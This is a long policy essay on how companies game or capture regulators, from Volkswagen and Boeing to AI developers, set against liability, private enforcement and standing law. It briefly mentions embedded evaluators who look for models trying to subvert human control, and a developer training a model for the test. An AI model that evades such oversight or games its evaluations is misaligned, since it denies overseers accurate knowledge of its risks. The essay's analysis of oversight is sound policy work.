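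Volkswagen fooled the EPA because the agency tested cars in a laboratory, using a driving routine that every manufacturer knew. Researchers at West Virginia University, working for a non-profit, fitted the cars with portable instruments, drove them on ordinary roads, and published the discrepancy in emissions in 2014. Volkswagen misled the EPA and California's regulators about the cause for over a year, and admitted the truth after the regulators threatened to withhold approval of its 2016 models. Volkswagen had gamed these regulators but not captured them, since they pursued the company once they had better evidence.

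A European Parliament inquiry reported in 2017 that no national authority had looked for software that cheated emissions tests, although officials had known for years that diesel cars polluted more on the road than in the laboratory. This was at least neglect, but whether it was capture depends on why the authorities didn't look.

Volkswagen settled with its American owners, the federal government and California in 2016 for up to $14.7 billion, including about $10 billion to buy back cars and compensate owners. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay a further $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. Owners got a great deal of money from their private suits, but the suits didn't uncover the fraud, because the EPA had already announced it when the owners sued.

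The case of Boeing's 737 MAX involved both gaming and capture. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control system called MCAS responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees who acted as its representatives. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of these employees reported undue pressure.

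The evidence of capture comes mainly from the September 2020 final report by the Democratic majority staff of the House transportation committee. The staff found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own engineers at Boeing's urging, for example on how to protect the MAX's rudder cables from engine debris. They also found that some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew a company test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator session, and that none of them told the agency. The report is partisan and doesn't have the weight of a court judgment, but the committee had internal Boeing and FAA documents for much of this.

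The gaming concerned pilot training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the FAA required simulator training for the MAX. In a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA unit that set training requirements. They had learned that MCAS could operate at much lower speeds than the unit believed, and they kept this to themselves. The unit left MCAS out of its report, and airlines left it out of their manuals. (A jury acquitted the one pilot whom prosecutors charged.)

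Under the agreement Boeing paid $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines. Only $244 million was a criminal fine, and $500 million went to a fund for the victims' families. In 2024 prosecutors said Boeing had broken the agreement, but in 2025 they asked the judge to drop the case, and he did, despite some families' objections. The families had more control over their own civil suits, which the FAA's approval of the plane didn't block. In 2021 Boeing accepted liability for the second crash, and the families suing over it gave up punitive damages in return.

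### Assessors inside the AI companies

Outside assessors of frontier models depend on the developers for nearly everything they see, although, unlike Boeing's certifiers, they aren't on the developers' payroll. In June 2026, the non-profit evaluator METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the results before METR could publish them (METR, 2026).

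Both OpenAI and Anthropic promised something better in September, after details of the Hugging Face attack came out. Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and internal tools, with about the same access as its own risk-assessment staff. OpenAI gave four organisations narrower assignments. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert human control. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within it. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. Transluce, a non-profit research lab,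 gets six weeks with a handful of models, and OpenAI must approve its staff and any further access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says this arrangement is "not comparable" to employee-like access, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo's team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

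Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. OpenAI's assessors also write their own reports, but with more limits on what they can publish. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Goodfire will publish some findings but works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That is a serious gap because some of the worst risks may arise before release, as Apollo argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Transluce will at least give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

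Anthropic and OpenAI can both have parts of the reports redacted. Anthropic limits redactions to categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). Anthropic decides what falls into each category, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove any non-public information. It can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce and Apollo can both tell readers how redactions affected their conclusions.

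So Anthropic's terms are better on all three counts on paper, but its redactions have still been heavy. METR spent eleven weeks at the company estimating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and published the result in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in that report, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The work began in August, so the broader right may be left over from an earlier arrangement. In METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, redactions affected the conclusions only in a few places that METR noted. Developers may redact more as assessors get closer to commercially valuable secrets, and readers then have to take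 the assessor's word.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to decline the audit. Gyges adds that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

The objection about independence is weaker than it looks. Anthropic doesn't pay METR, which also refuses donations from AI companies and their staff, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). METR has also published criticism of Anthropic. In a May review of the company's argument that its models posed little risk of automating AI research, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, and agreed only because of other evidence.

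The objection about authority is much harder to answer. METR's team has access by invitation, whereas the bank examiners to whom Anthropic compares it have a legal right to be in the building. METR has funding from outside the industry, which Wei and colleagues recommend as a protection against the capture of private auditors, but guaranteed access would require a statute. Anthropic aims to have a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators.

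### Whether liability is harder to game

If the law makes Corvid pay for the harm its model causes, Corvid can't satisfy it just by passing a test. Under strict liability, the test score is irrelevant, because the clinics lost their computers either way. Under negligence, a passing score helps Corvid somewhat, because courts judge reasonable care partly by industry practice. It would help far more under a law that protected certified companies from suits. A drawback of liability for harm is that somebody has to be hurt first.

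Liability for breaching a documented duty doesn't have that drawback, but companies can game it like any other rule. If Corvid's framework promises almost nothing, a private plaintiff will have as much trouble proving a breach as the attorney general would. Plaintiffs do better with a claim that doesn't depend on the gamed measurement. Volkswagen's owners argued that the company had sold them "clean diesel" cars that weren't clean, a claim they could make even though the cars had passed the bench test. A statute that banned misleading statements about a model's safety would give the victims of a gamed test a similar claim.

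But plaintiffs need evidence, and companies can keep it from them. One of Volkswagen's three felonies was obstruction of justice, because employees had deleted documents when they heard that an order to preserve them was coming. More cautious companies avoid creating the documents. In his 2024 ruling that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, Judge Amit Mehta remarked on how far the company went to avoid leaving a paper trail for regulators and litigants, but he declined to impose sanctions for it.

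An AI developer can do the same with safety research by not running a test whose result might look bad in court, or by having lawyers commission the test so that the result is privileged. It can also word its public documents carefully. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that Anthropic was more hesitant in a private version, which METR read. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two. It suspected that this was too high, but also called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The public statement wasn't false, but anyone who read only that version would have thought the company more certain than it was.

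Courts can punish a company for destroying evidence it had a duty to keep, but they can do much less about a test that nobody ran. Legislators who want liability to work therefore have to require developers to run certain tests and keep the results. Companies can game that duty too, but a court can check whether test results exist far more easily than whether a model is safe.

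## Whether a separate enforcer is harder to capture

A company that can lobby, hire or wear down agency officials can try the same with judges, attorneys general and plaintiffs' lawyers. A second enforcer therefore helps only if the company must spend additional money or effort to stop it. Economists have modeled this problem since the 1970s. Most of the models are about bribes, but the same equations apply to a job offer to an official, or a donation to the politician who appoints the official, as long as the company gives something of value and the enforcer is lenient in return.

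### An enforcer who keeps the fine

Three years after his paper on capture, George Stigler returned to the subject with Gary Becker. Their paper, *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974), concerns the gap between what an offender stands to lose and what an enforcer stands to gain.

Suppose an agency official discovers that Corvid skipped a required test, and that the penalty is $1 million. If the official reports the violation, the state keeps the penalty and the official gets a better chance of promotion, worth perhaps $50,000 to them. If Corvid offers $200,000 in future consulting fees for staying silent, both Corvid and the official do better than if the official reports it. Both would also gain from any other bribe between $50,000 and $1 million.

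Let f be the fine and r the enforcer's reward for a successful case. Corvid will pay any bribe smaller than f, and the enforcer will accept any bribe larger than r, so they can make a deal whenever r < f. Becker and Stigler proposed to close the gap by setting r = f. Private people and firms would investigate offences, take offenders to court and keep the whole fine. If they lost, they would pay the defendant's legal costs.

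A private enforcer who can win $1 million from Corvid has no reason to settle for $200,000. If Corvid settles for $1 million, it has in effect paid the fine, and the law deters as well as it would have after a trial. A real plaintiff would accept somewhat less, since trials cost money and can go wrong. But that discount depends on the strength of the case, and Corvid can't increase the discount with the prospect of a job.

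American private suits match this proposal only in part. A patient who sues alone for $1,000 in statutory damages keeps the $1,000. In a class action, the lawyers make most of the decisions but get only a share of the money. If Corvid owes 40,000 patients $40 million and the lawyers expect a quarter of it, r is $10 million and f is $40 million. Corvid could offer a settlement that pays the lawyers their $10 million and the patients $5 million, and the lawyers would lose nothing by accepting. This is one reason federal court rules require a judge to approve class settlements.

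An attorney general is more like an agency official than like Becker and Stigler's private enforcer, because the penalty usually goes to the state. An elected attorney general can benefit a lot from winning a famous case, but also from the support of a large donor.

### Too much enforcement, or too little

Landes and Posner (1974) replied in *The Private Enforcement of Law* that enforcers who keep the whole fine would bring too many cases. A government can save money on inspectors by catching few offenders and fining them heavily. If a skipped test does $1 million of harm on average and inspectors catch one in ten, a fine of $10 million makes the expected penalty equal to the harm. Public enforcers can leave the detection rate at one in ten because they don't profit from raising it. Private enforcers who keep the $10 million will spend more on investigations until competition eliminates their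 profit. If they end up catching four in ten, the expected penalty is four times the harm, and much of the money spent on investigations is wasted.

Landes and Posner point out that taxing the enforcers to discourage them brings back the bribery that private enforcement was supposed to prevent. If the government takes $6 million of each $10 million fine, the enforcer keeps only $4 million, so Corvid and the enforcer can both gain from a quiet payment of $7 million. Legislators face the same trade-off when they decide how much of a penalty a private plaintiff may keep.

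Landes and Posner also noticed that an offender could turn itself in. Corvid could arrange for a friendly enforcer to sue first, collect the fine and hand it back. In a class action, Corvid might instead look for the law firm willing to settle for the least, since an approved settlement generally binds every class member who hasn't opted out. The judge who reviews the settlement is again the main protection.

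Landes and Posner acknowledge that they compared private enforcement with an ideal public enforcer. A captured agency is far from ideal, so their comparison does not show that public enforcement is better in practice.

People who worry that nobody will enforce AI law may find it odd to worry about too much enforcement. Polinsky (1979), in *Private Versus Public Enforcement of Fines*, reached the opposite conclusion for the most harmful activities. Private enforcers have to at least break even. If p is the probability that they catch an offender, N the number of people who still offend, and c(p) the cost of catching that share of them, then

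p × f × N ≥ c(p).

As the probability of punishment and the size of the fine rise, fewer people offend. Perfect deterrence would bring in no fines, but enforcers would still have to pay their staff, which a public agency can do at a loss.

Suppose it costs $20 million a year to watch ten frontier developers closely enough to catch every skipped test, and the fine for each is $5 million. Private enforcers need to collect four fines a year to cover that cost. If developers know they will be caught and stop skipping tests, the enforcers lose $20 million a year and start watching less closely.

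As the harm from an offense increases, society wants more deterrence, but more deterrence leaves less fine revenue to pay for enforcement. Polinsky showed that beyond some level of harm, private enforcement provides too little deterrence even when private enforcers are much cheaper than public ones. The result assumes a limit on how much offenders can pay, and it is clearest when the right penalty could deter all of them. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* strengthens the point for a single enforcer paid per detection, which may refuse to monitor intensively because deterrence would reduce its income.

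Catastrophic AI risk is a clear case of large harm, so Polinsky's argument is a good reason not to replace the agency with private suits. It is a weaker objection to using them as a backstop. While the agency does its job, plaintiffs will find few violations and earn little. If the agency is captured and developers start skipping tests, plaintiffs will have more violations to sue over and will earn more by finding them. But law firms with expertise in AI testing might not stay in business while the agency is working well.

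### Informers and the price of silence

*Corruption and Private Law Enforcement* (Garoupa and Klerman, 2010) considers cases where private enforcers get less than the full fine, as they usually do. The amount of bribery then depends on how many enforcers can bring the case. If there is only one, a single bribe protects Corvid completely. If many enforcers know about the offence and any of them can sue, Corvid could still be sued however many it pays, so it has no reason to bribe any of them. But if only one of the many knows, that enforcer can sell their silence just as a sole enforcer could.

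They tested this against English history, because England left most prosecutions to private people until at least the middle of the nineteenth century.

Private informers prosecuted minor offences, from missing Church of England services to exporting brass illegally, and often kept half the fine. The law forbade them to settle privately, but prosecutions for doing so were rare. Elizabeth I and James I sometimes granted one person the sole right to enforce a particular law, and these monopolists became notorious for blackmail. Complaints about one of them, Sir Stephen Proctor, were so serious that James had to imprison him in the Tower of London, and the House of Commons refused to grant new taxes unless the king revoked the monopoly. Where anyone could inform, well-known offenders sometimes refused to pay off an informer because they expected another to come along.

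Paying enforcers more than the offender loses gives them a reason to manufacture offences. Under a 1744 statute, anyone who brought a beggar before a magistrate received ten shillings, while the beggar faced a few days in a house of correction. Some people paid beggars to break the law and shared the reward with them. Polinsky suggested that governments could sometimes fix private enforcement by paying enforcers something other than the fine. That proposal runs into the same problem when the fine brings in too little, because the government would then have to pay enforcers more than the fine.

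In the Middle Ages, victims could prosecute many crimes themselves through a procedure called an appeal, but they received none of the fine. Klerman estimates that about 40% of appeals in the early thirteenth century ended in a settlement. Around the middle of the century, royal judges began sending abandoned cases to a jury anyway. Offenders could no longer avoid trial by paying their victims, and settlements became less common. But victims had also lost their main reason to prosecute, and the number of appeals fell by more than half.

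Garoupa and Klerman treat all these settlements as bribes, which is too harsh for modern private suits because they exist partly to compensate the victim. Their point about the number of enforcers still applies. A law that only the attorney general can enforce, such as California's SB 53, creates a monopoly like those James I granted, though an elected official holds it. If Corvid persuades that official to settle cheaply, nobody else in the state can enforce that law against it. Similar laws in other states would add enforcers.

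Their point about information is a bigger problem for AI. If Corvid skips a test, perhaps a dozen of its engineers know, and Corvid can offer each of them a generous severance package with a confidentiality clause. In New York, potential plaintiffs can't get incident reports from the agency either. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell 2005) also argues that the case for private enforcement depends on who knows the violator's identity. A public register of which tests each developer had run would make it much harder to buy silence, because thousands of people could read it.

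### One monitor before the accident and another after

Under the backstop proposal, an agency would inspect developers before an accident and a court would examine them separately, often after one. *The Public Management of Risk* (Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet, 2010) models nearly this arrangement. Both monitors in the model can be corrupted, which makes it a harder test of the third premise than a model with an honest judge.

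In the model, a firm decides whether to take care. Care costs money and makes an accident less likely, but outsiders can't observe it without investigating. The firm has no assets that anyone could seize after an accident, so the threat of damages achieves nothing. The state instead offers the firm a reward if no accident happens. Hiriart and colleagues model this as a payment, but it could be lighter regulation in future or approval for the next product. The state withholds the reward if an inspector proves that the firm was careless. Events then run as follows:

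1. The firm takes care or doesn't.
2. An inspector may investigate, and either finds proof of what the firm did or finds nothing.
3. An accident happens or doesn't.
4. If there is an accident and the inspector has reported nothing, a second monitor, such as a judge, may investigate. This monitor may find proof of carelessness and, if the two monitors are separate, will then also discover any bribe to the inspector.

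Suppose the inspector has found proof that the firm was careless, and the firm offers a bribe to keep it quiet. The state can prevent this by paying the inspector for producing evidence, but the payment must be worth at least as much to the inspector as the best bribe the firm can afford. The better arrangement is therefore the one that lets the state prevent bribery with a smaller payment.

Whether a separate enforcer is harder to capture depends on the cost of hiding bribes. Hiriart and colleagues assume that this cost rises faster than the bribe does, because large payments are harder to conceal. Suppose the cost is the square of the payment. Hiding two payments of 5 then costs 50 in total (25 each), while hiding one payment of 10 costs 100. The firm therefore prefers to spread its bribes over as many situations as possible.

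If the same agency investigates before and after an accident, the firm can promise it the same modest bribe whatever happens. If a separate agency investigates afterward, the firm gains nothing by promising the first inspector a bribe for cases where the second investigation succeeds, because that investigation would expose the deal. The firm has to offer a larger bribe in the remaining cases, and it loses more of the money in hiding the payment.

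Let t be the firm's reward for avoiding an accident and π0 the probability that a careless firm avoids one. The inspector's silence is then worth B = π0 × t to the firm. Let k(b) be what a bribe of b is worth to the inspector after the costs of hiding it. As b gets larger, k(b) rises more and more slowly. With a single agency, the state has to pay the inspector

k(B).

With separate monitors, let α be the probability that no successful second investigation takes place. The firm can pay only in those cases, so it can afford a bribe of B/α, and the state has to pay the inspector

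α × k(B/α).

This is less than k(B) whenever α is less than 1. Hiriart and colleagues conclude that separating the monitors leaves society better off for any given probabilities of investigation.

Let B be 10 and k(b) = b − 0.02b². A single agency can receive a bribe of 10, which is worth 8 after the cost of hiding it, so the state must pay a reward of 8 to keep it honest. Now suppose that a careless firm has a 40% chance of an accident and that a separate judge would prove carelessness in half of those cases, which makes α 0.8. The firm can offer 12.5, which is worth 9.375 to the inspector. But the inspector has only an 80% chance of getting it, so the offer is worth 7.5 and the state saves 0.5 on each reward.

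If inspectors were always honest, the second monitor in this model, a judge, would be useless, because the firm has nothing left to lose after an accident. The judge helps only by making the inspector harder to bribe. Separating the two roles also leads to more investigations after accidents and, when proof is hard to find, more inspections before them. Hiriart and colleagues therefore think that tougher regulation and tougher prosecution should go together, though they warn that this may require larger budgets.

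They give Canadian aviation as an example of such a separation. Canada's Department of Transport once set safety standards, licensed airlines, ran airports and investigated crashes, so it sometimes had to judge its own work. After strong concern about the department's independence from the industry, the government created a separate Canadian Aviation Safety Board to investigate accidents.

The result disappears if the cost of hiding a bribe is proportional to its size, because an 80% chance of 12.5 is then worth the same as a certain 10, and separation gains nothing. Hiriart and colleagues also rule out deals between the two monitors and assume that each expects the other to be honest. They relax this last assumption in an extension, where the firm can try to buy the judge's silence too. The state then has to reward the judge as well, and separation is better only if inspections before the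 accident are frequent enough.

Rising costs are a reasonable assumption for jobs and money. Corvid can hire three former officials at normal salaries without much comment, but newspapers would notice if it hired one at ten times the normal salary. The assumption is much less reasonable for persuasion. If Corvid has prepared a convincing briefing on why the science of testing is too immature for strict rules, it can give the same briefing to a judge at almost no extra cost. A separate enforcer should therefore protect better against favours than against agenda-setting.

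The gain also depends on how often the second monitor appears. If a careless firm has only a 1% chance of an accident, and the judge again proves carelessness half the time, α is 0.995. The state's payment to the inspector then falls from 8 to 7.99, which hardly justifies the cost of a court. The formula from Hiriart and colleagues implies that a second monitor who waits for a rare disaster adds little unless the stakes are very large. They mention nuclear power as an industry where separation is attractive because the firm has so much at stake. A plaintiff who can sue over a skipped test before anyone is hurt would be much more likely to appear, so a bribed inspector would have more to fear.

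Hiriart and colleagues describe a different argument for having separate enforcers, from Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort's 1998 and 1999 papers. In their models, two regulators each know a different fact about the same firm. Each has to bargain over a bribe without knowing what the other knows, which makes corrupt deals harder to strike. An AI agency that saw only test results and a court that saw only internal emails would be in roughly that position.

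Dividing power can also make corruption worse. Shleifer and Vishny's *Corruption* (1993), which Hiriart and colleagues discuss, describes officials who each control the same firm and set their bribes separately. Together, they demand more than a single corrupt official would.

Boyer and Porrini (2004), in *Modelling the choice between regulation and liability in terms of social welfare*, compared a regulator who may be captured with a liability system but, as Hiriart and colleagues point out, assumed that the courts can't be captured. This assumption favours liability, yet regulation is still sometimes better, depending on the cost of care, the size of the damage, the cost of raising public money and how badly captured the regulator is.

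An earlier version, *Law versus Regulation* (2000), gives one reason. In it, a bank that lends to a polluting firm is liable for any damage the firm can't pay for. The bank or regulator overseeing the firm has to leave it extra profit to get it to take care. The bank sees that profit only as a cost, so it tolerates carelessness too often. A captured regulator wants the firm to profit, so it demands a high level of care more often than an honest regulator would. This strange result depends on the regulator rewarding firms for being careful. Nobody pays Corvid to test its models well, so the ordinary worry about lax rules is more relevant to an AI agency.

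### When a company can fight any enforcer

The United States has already tried relying on courts to control large companies. Before 1900, judges dealt with most disputes over industrial accidents, unsafe food and railroad pricing. Between 1887 and 1917, legislators handed much of this work to agencies. *The Rise of the Regulatory State* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) argues that legislators did so because large companies had learned to defeat the courts.

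Companies had better lawyers than the people they injured and could delay a case for years, and some bribed judges and juries. The political machine that ran New York City put Albert Cardozo on the state's Supreme Court, where he released criminals with ties to it. According to studies that Glaeser and Shleifer cite, the families of workers killed in industrial accidents received eight months' pay on average, and about 40% received nothing.

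Glaeser and Shleifer call all these methods subversion, which costs the company X. If the fine is larger than X, the company pays X to avoid it. If the fine is smaller, the company pays the fine. A fine can therefore fail because it is too large, as well as because it is too small.

Suppose care costs C for each unit of a firm's scale S, so a firm of scale S has to spend SC in total. The probability of an accident is P1 without care and P2 with it. An inspector catches a careless firm with probability p. The smallest fine that makes care worthwhile depends on the type of law:

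- **Regulation.** A careless firm pays with probability p, so the fine must exceed SC/p.
- **Negligence.** A careless firm pays only if it has an accident, which happens with probability P1, so the fine must exceed SC/P1.
- **Strict liability.** A firm pays after any accident, careful or not. Care reduces the chance of paying only by P1 − P2, so the fine must exceed SC/(P1 − P2).

Glaeser and Shleifer assume that inspectors catch carelessness more often than carelessness causes accidents, which means that p is greater than P1. Regulation therefore needs the smallest fine. Take C = 10, p = 0.5, P1 = 0.05, P2 = 0.01 and X = 100, with the amounts of money in millions of dollars:

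| Scale of the firm | Fine under regulation | Fine under negligence | Fine under strict liability | What works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6 | 60 | 75 | All three |
| 1 | 20 | 200 | 250 | Regulation only |
| 10 | 200 | 2,000 | 2,500 | None |

For a small firm, every fine in its row is lower than the $100 million (X) it would need to defeat the law. A middle-sized firm complies with regulation but fights the lawsuits. The largest firm fights everything, and it pays less per unit of business than a smaller firm that subverts the law, because X is the same for both. Glaeser and Shleifer think American companies moved down this table in the nineteenth century as railroads and factories grew, and that regulation became the best option along the way. When X is very low compared with the size of firms, they recommend no rule at all, because companies would only waste money defeating it.

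Liability can still catch up with regulation if courts are harder to subvert than agencies. Glaeser and Shleifer treat the two as equally easy to subvert, using the same X for both, so regulation does better in their model only because its fines are smaller. With the numbers above, a court would have to be ten times as expensive to subvert as the agency (p divided by P1) for negligence law to work for firms of the same size, and 12.5 times as expensive for strict liability. If carelessness caused an accident only once in a thousand cases, the figure for negligence would be 500 times, and it is hard to believe that any court is that much better protected.

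Capture also lowers p. If a captured agency inspects so rarely that it catches only one careless firm in fifty, the fine needed under regulation rises to 500 for a firm of scale 1, which is more than either kind of liability requires. Gaming has the same effect, since a company that trains its model for the test is less likely to be caught. The advantage of regulation therefore depends on continued inspections, and liability is meant as a backstop for when they have stopped.

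Glaeser and Shleifer compare inspections with damages after an accident, and their reasoning extends to private suits over the breach of a safety duty, which they don't discuss. If private plaintiffs discover one skipped test in four, a penalty of 40 will make a firm of scale 1 run the test. That is well below 100, so the firm has no reason to subvert the law. In this model, a penalty for the violation itself, which someone can detect before any harm, works like regulation even though a court imposes it. A giant firm has the most reason to fight damages for a rare disaster.

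This distinction is separate from the usual one between public and private enforcement. A law that gave patients $1,000 each for leaked records would count as liability for an accident, because nobody could sue until the records leaked. A law that let them sue over the skipped test would count as regulation. The largest developers may still be in the bottom row of the table, where even a penalty for the violation would have to be 400 and they would rather fight it.

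A separate enforcer also helps only if a firm has to subvert it separately. Glaeser and Shleifer assume that a firm builds up its capacity to hurt enforcers in advance and can then use it at no further cost. If Corvid spends its money hiring officials from one agency, it will have to spend more to stop the plaintiffs. If it spends the money persuading Congress to preempt state AI laws, it may stop the attorney general and the plaintiffs together, and having two enforcers wouldn't have helped.

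The type of plaintiff also matters. Glaeser and Shleifer note that defendants find it much harder to subvert a court when a powerful regulator brings the case than when individual victims do. An attorney general clearly has this advantage. A class action gives victims some of the same strength because a single large award can pay for good lawyers, but a larger award also gives the company more reason to fight.

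The history is disputed. Glaeser and Shleifer say that industry vehemently opposed the new regulation, whereas the historian Gabriel Kolko argued in 1963 that big business had wanted much of it. *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business* contrasts Stigler's theory with Shleifer's, in which regulation spread because it was an efficient way to control business. Glaeser and Shleifer accept that the capture of regulators had become an important problem by the later twentieth century, while worries about corrupt judges had receded. This gives some support for a second enforcer in America today, though their nineteenth-century evidence is a reason not to rely on courts when the defendant is enormous.

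### Reasons to combine liability and regulation without capture

Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) sets out four factors for choosing between the two, none of which involves corrupt officials.

Liability works better when companies know more about the danger than regulators do, because it lets the companies choose the precautions. Corvid knows more than regulators about its own model, but the government may know more about who is trying to build a biological weapon.

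Van der Merwe and colleagues also point out that damages beyond what a company can pay add no deterrence, which favours regulation over liability for catastrophic risks.

The chance of escaping a suit also favours regulation, because victims may not know who harmed them or may be unable to prove it. For example, a clinic whose computers have been locked by a worm might never learn that Corvid's model wrote it.

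Liability costs little to administer until someone sues, while an agency needs staff every year, even if nothing goes wrong. This usually favours liability, but there are so few frontier developers that inspecting all of them would be cheap compared with the possible harm.

A statutory penalty for skipping a test does better than ordinary liability on two of these factors. Legislators can set it at an amount the company can pay, and the plaintiff doesn't have to trace harm to the model. But legislators or an agency have to decide in advance which tests are worth running, so the penalty lacks part of liability's advantage in knowledge.

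Shavell also modeled the choice between regulation and liability mathematically in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). In the model, regulators don't know enough about each company's risk to set the right standard, and some companies escape suits or can't pay for all the harm they do. Because the two methods fail for different reasons, using both is generally better than using either alone. This gives legislators a reason to let people sue even if they trust the agency completely.

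## Private rights of action and what the biometric privacy laws show

The fourth premise of the backstop argument is that private rights of action let people outside the agency enforce the law. But a statute that lets people sue may never produce a case unless it also provides for damages large enough to justify a suit, a way for lawyers to get paid, and access to evidence from inside the company.

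### What a private suit needs

In the example of Corvid's skipped test and the 40,000 patients whose records leaked, the statute has to specify who may sue. It could allow suits by anyone whose records leaked, anyone "aggrieved" by a violation, or any resident of the state. If it names nobody, the patients have to persuade a judge that legislators meant to let them sue. Federal judges have rarely accepted that argument since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), but state judges are sometimes more receptive. In *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, an October 2025 paper opposing private suits over AI, Goldberg and Hansen cite a Minnesota decision that let patients sue for their own medical records under a law that didn't mention such suits. They advise legislators to rule out private suits expressly, as New York's legislators did in the RAISE Act.

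Legislators also have to decide whether people can sue over a violation alone or only after somebody is hurt. The Illinois Supreme Court faced this question under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), which requires companies to get written consent before they collect fingerprints or face scans. The amusement park company Six Flags had taken a 14-year-old boy's thumbprint for a season pass without his mother's written consent. Nobody had stolen or misused the print. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the court let the suit go ahead, reasoning that making people wait for an injury would defeat the purpose of a preventive law. If a testing law requires an injury, nobody can sue Corvid in the four months between the launch and the worm.

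Statutory damages of a fixed $1,000 per patient remove the need to prove individual losses. Without them, each patient has to prove a loss from the leak of their medical record, which is hard to value. Proving 40,000 separate losses would also be slow, and a judge may refuse to combine the claims if most of the trial would concern individual patients.

In American courts, each side normally pays its own lawyers, even if it wins. No lawyer will take a case at an hourly rate if the patient would have to spend $200,000 to win $1,000. BIPA addresses this by letting a court order the losing company to pay the winner's lawyers. A class action also helps, by making the total large enough for the lawyers to take a share. If the statute or a contract rules out class actions, perhaps forty of the 40,000 patients will sue on their own, and Corvid's exposure falls from $40 million to $40,000.

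The patients also need Corvid's test logs. Each side in a lawsuit can demand documents from the other through discovery. But a federal judge will dismiss the case before discovery unless the complaint contains facts that make the violation plausible, and most state courts require some facts too. BIPA plaintiffs could easily meet this requirement, because a worker who scans a fingerprint to clock in knows about the scan and whether there was a consent form. Corvid's patients don't know that the test was skipped.

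### Injury, state courts and arbitration

Even if a statute includes all of this, federal courts may not hear the suit. Article III of the US Constitution limits federal courts to real disputes, and the Supreme Court has interpreted that to require a plaintiff with a concrete injury.

The leading case is *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit reporting company, had sold a service that compared people's first and last names with a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers. A car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez after his credit report flagged him as a possible match. He sued for himself and 8,184 others with the same false flag, and a jury awarded them more than $60 million. But TransUnion had sent the misleading reports to businesses for only 1,853 of the 8,185. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the other 6,332 could not sue for damages in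 federal court, because the false flag had stayed in the company's internal files.

A skipped test is much like that unread file. The Court compared the 6,332 people whose files went unread to a woman who drives home near a reckless driver and arrives safely, which it called "cause for celebration, not a lawsuit". Goldberg and Hansen quote this passage with approval. It fairly describes why the woman shouldn't get damages, but somebody still has to stop the driver. Normally the police do that, and they can act without having been injured themselves. The backstop proposal is for cases where the oversight agency, which should play the role of the police, has stopped looking for violations.

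An earlier case, *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), concerned a website that published false information about a man's education and wealth. The Supreme Court sent the case back to the appeals court to examine the injury more closely, and in 2017 the appeals court found that Robins had been injured. Goldberg and Hansen overstate the ruling when they write that the Supreme Court held that the case should be dismissed. False statements about a person can be enough of an injury to sue over, although a missing safety test probably isn't.

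The Article III injury rule doesn't bind state courts. Illinois judges hear BIPA claims from people who have lost nothing, and North Carolina's Supreme Court held in 2021 that its state constitution doesn't require an injury when a statute gives someone the right to sue. Texas courts broadly follow the federal rule. A company can usually move a large class action from state to federal court, but if the plaintiffs have no concrete injury, the federal judge has to send it back. The injury rule therefore often determines which court hears a case, and ends the case only where the state's courts apply a similar rule. Justice Clarence Thomas suggested in his *TransUnion* dissent that the company's win might be a pyrrhic victory for this reason.

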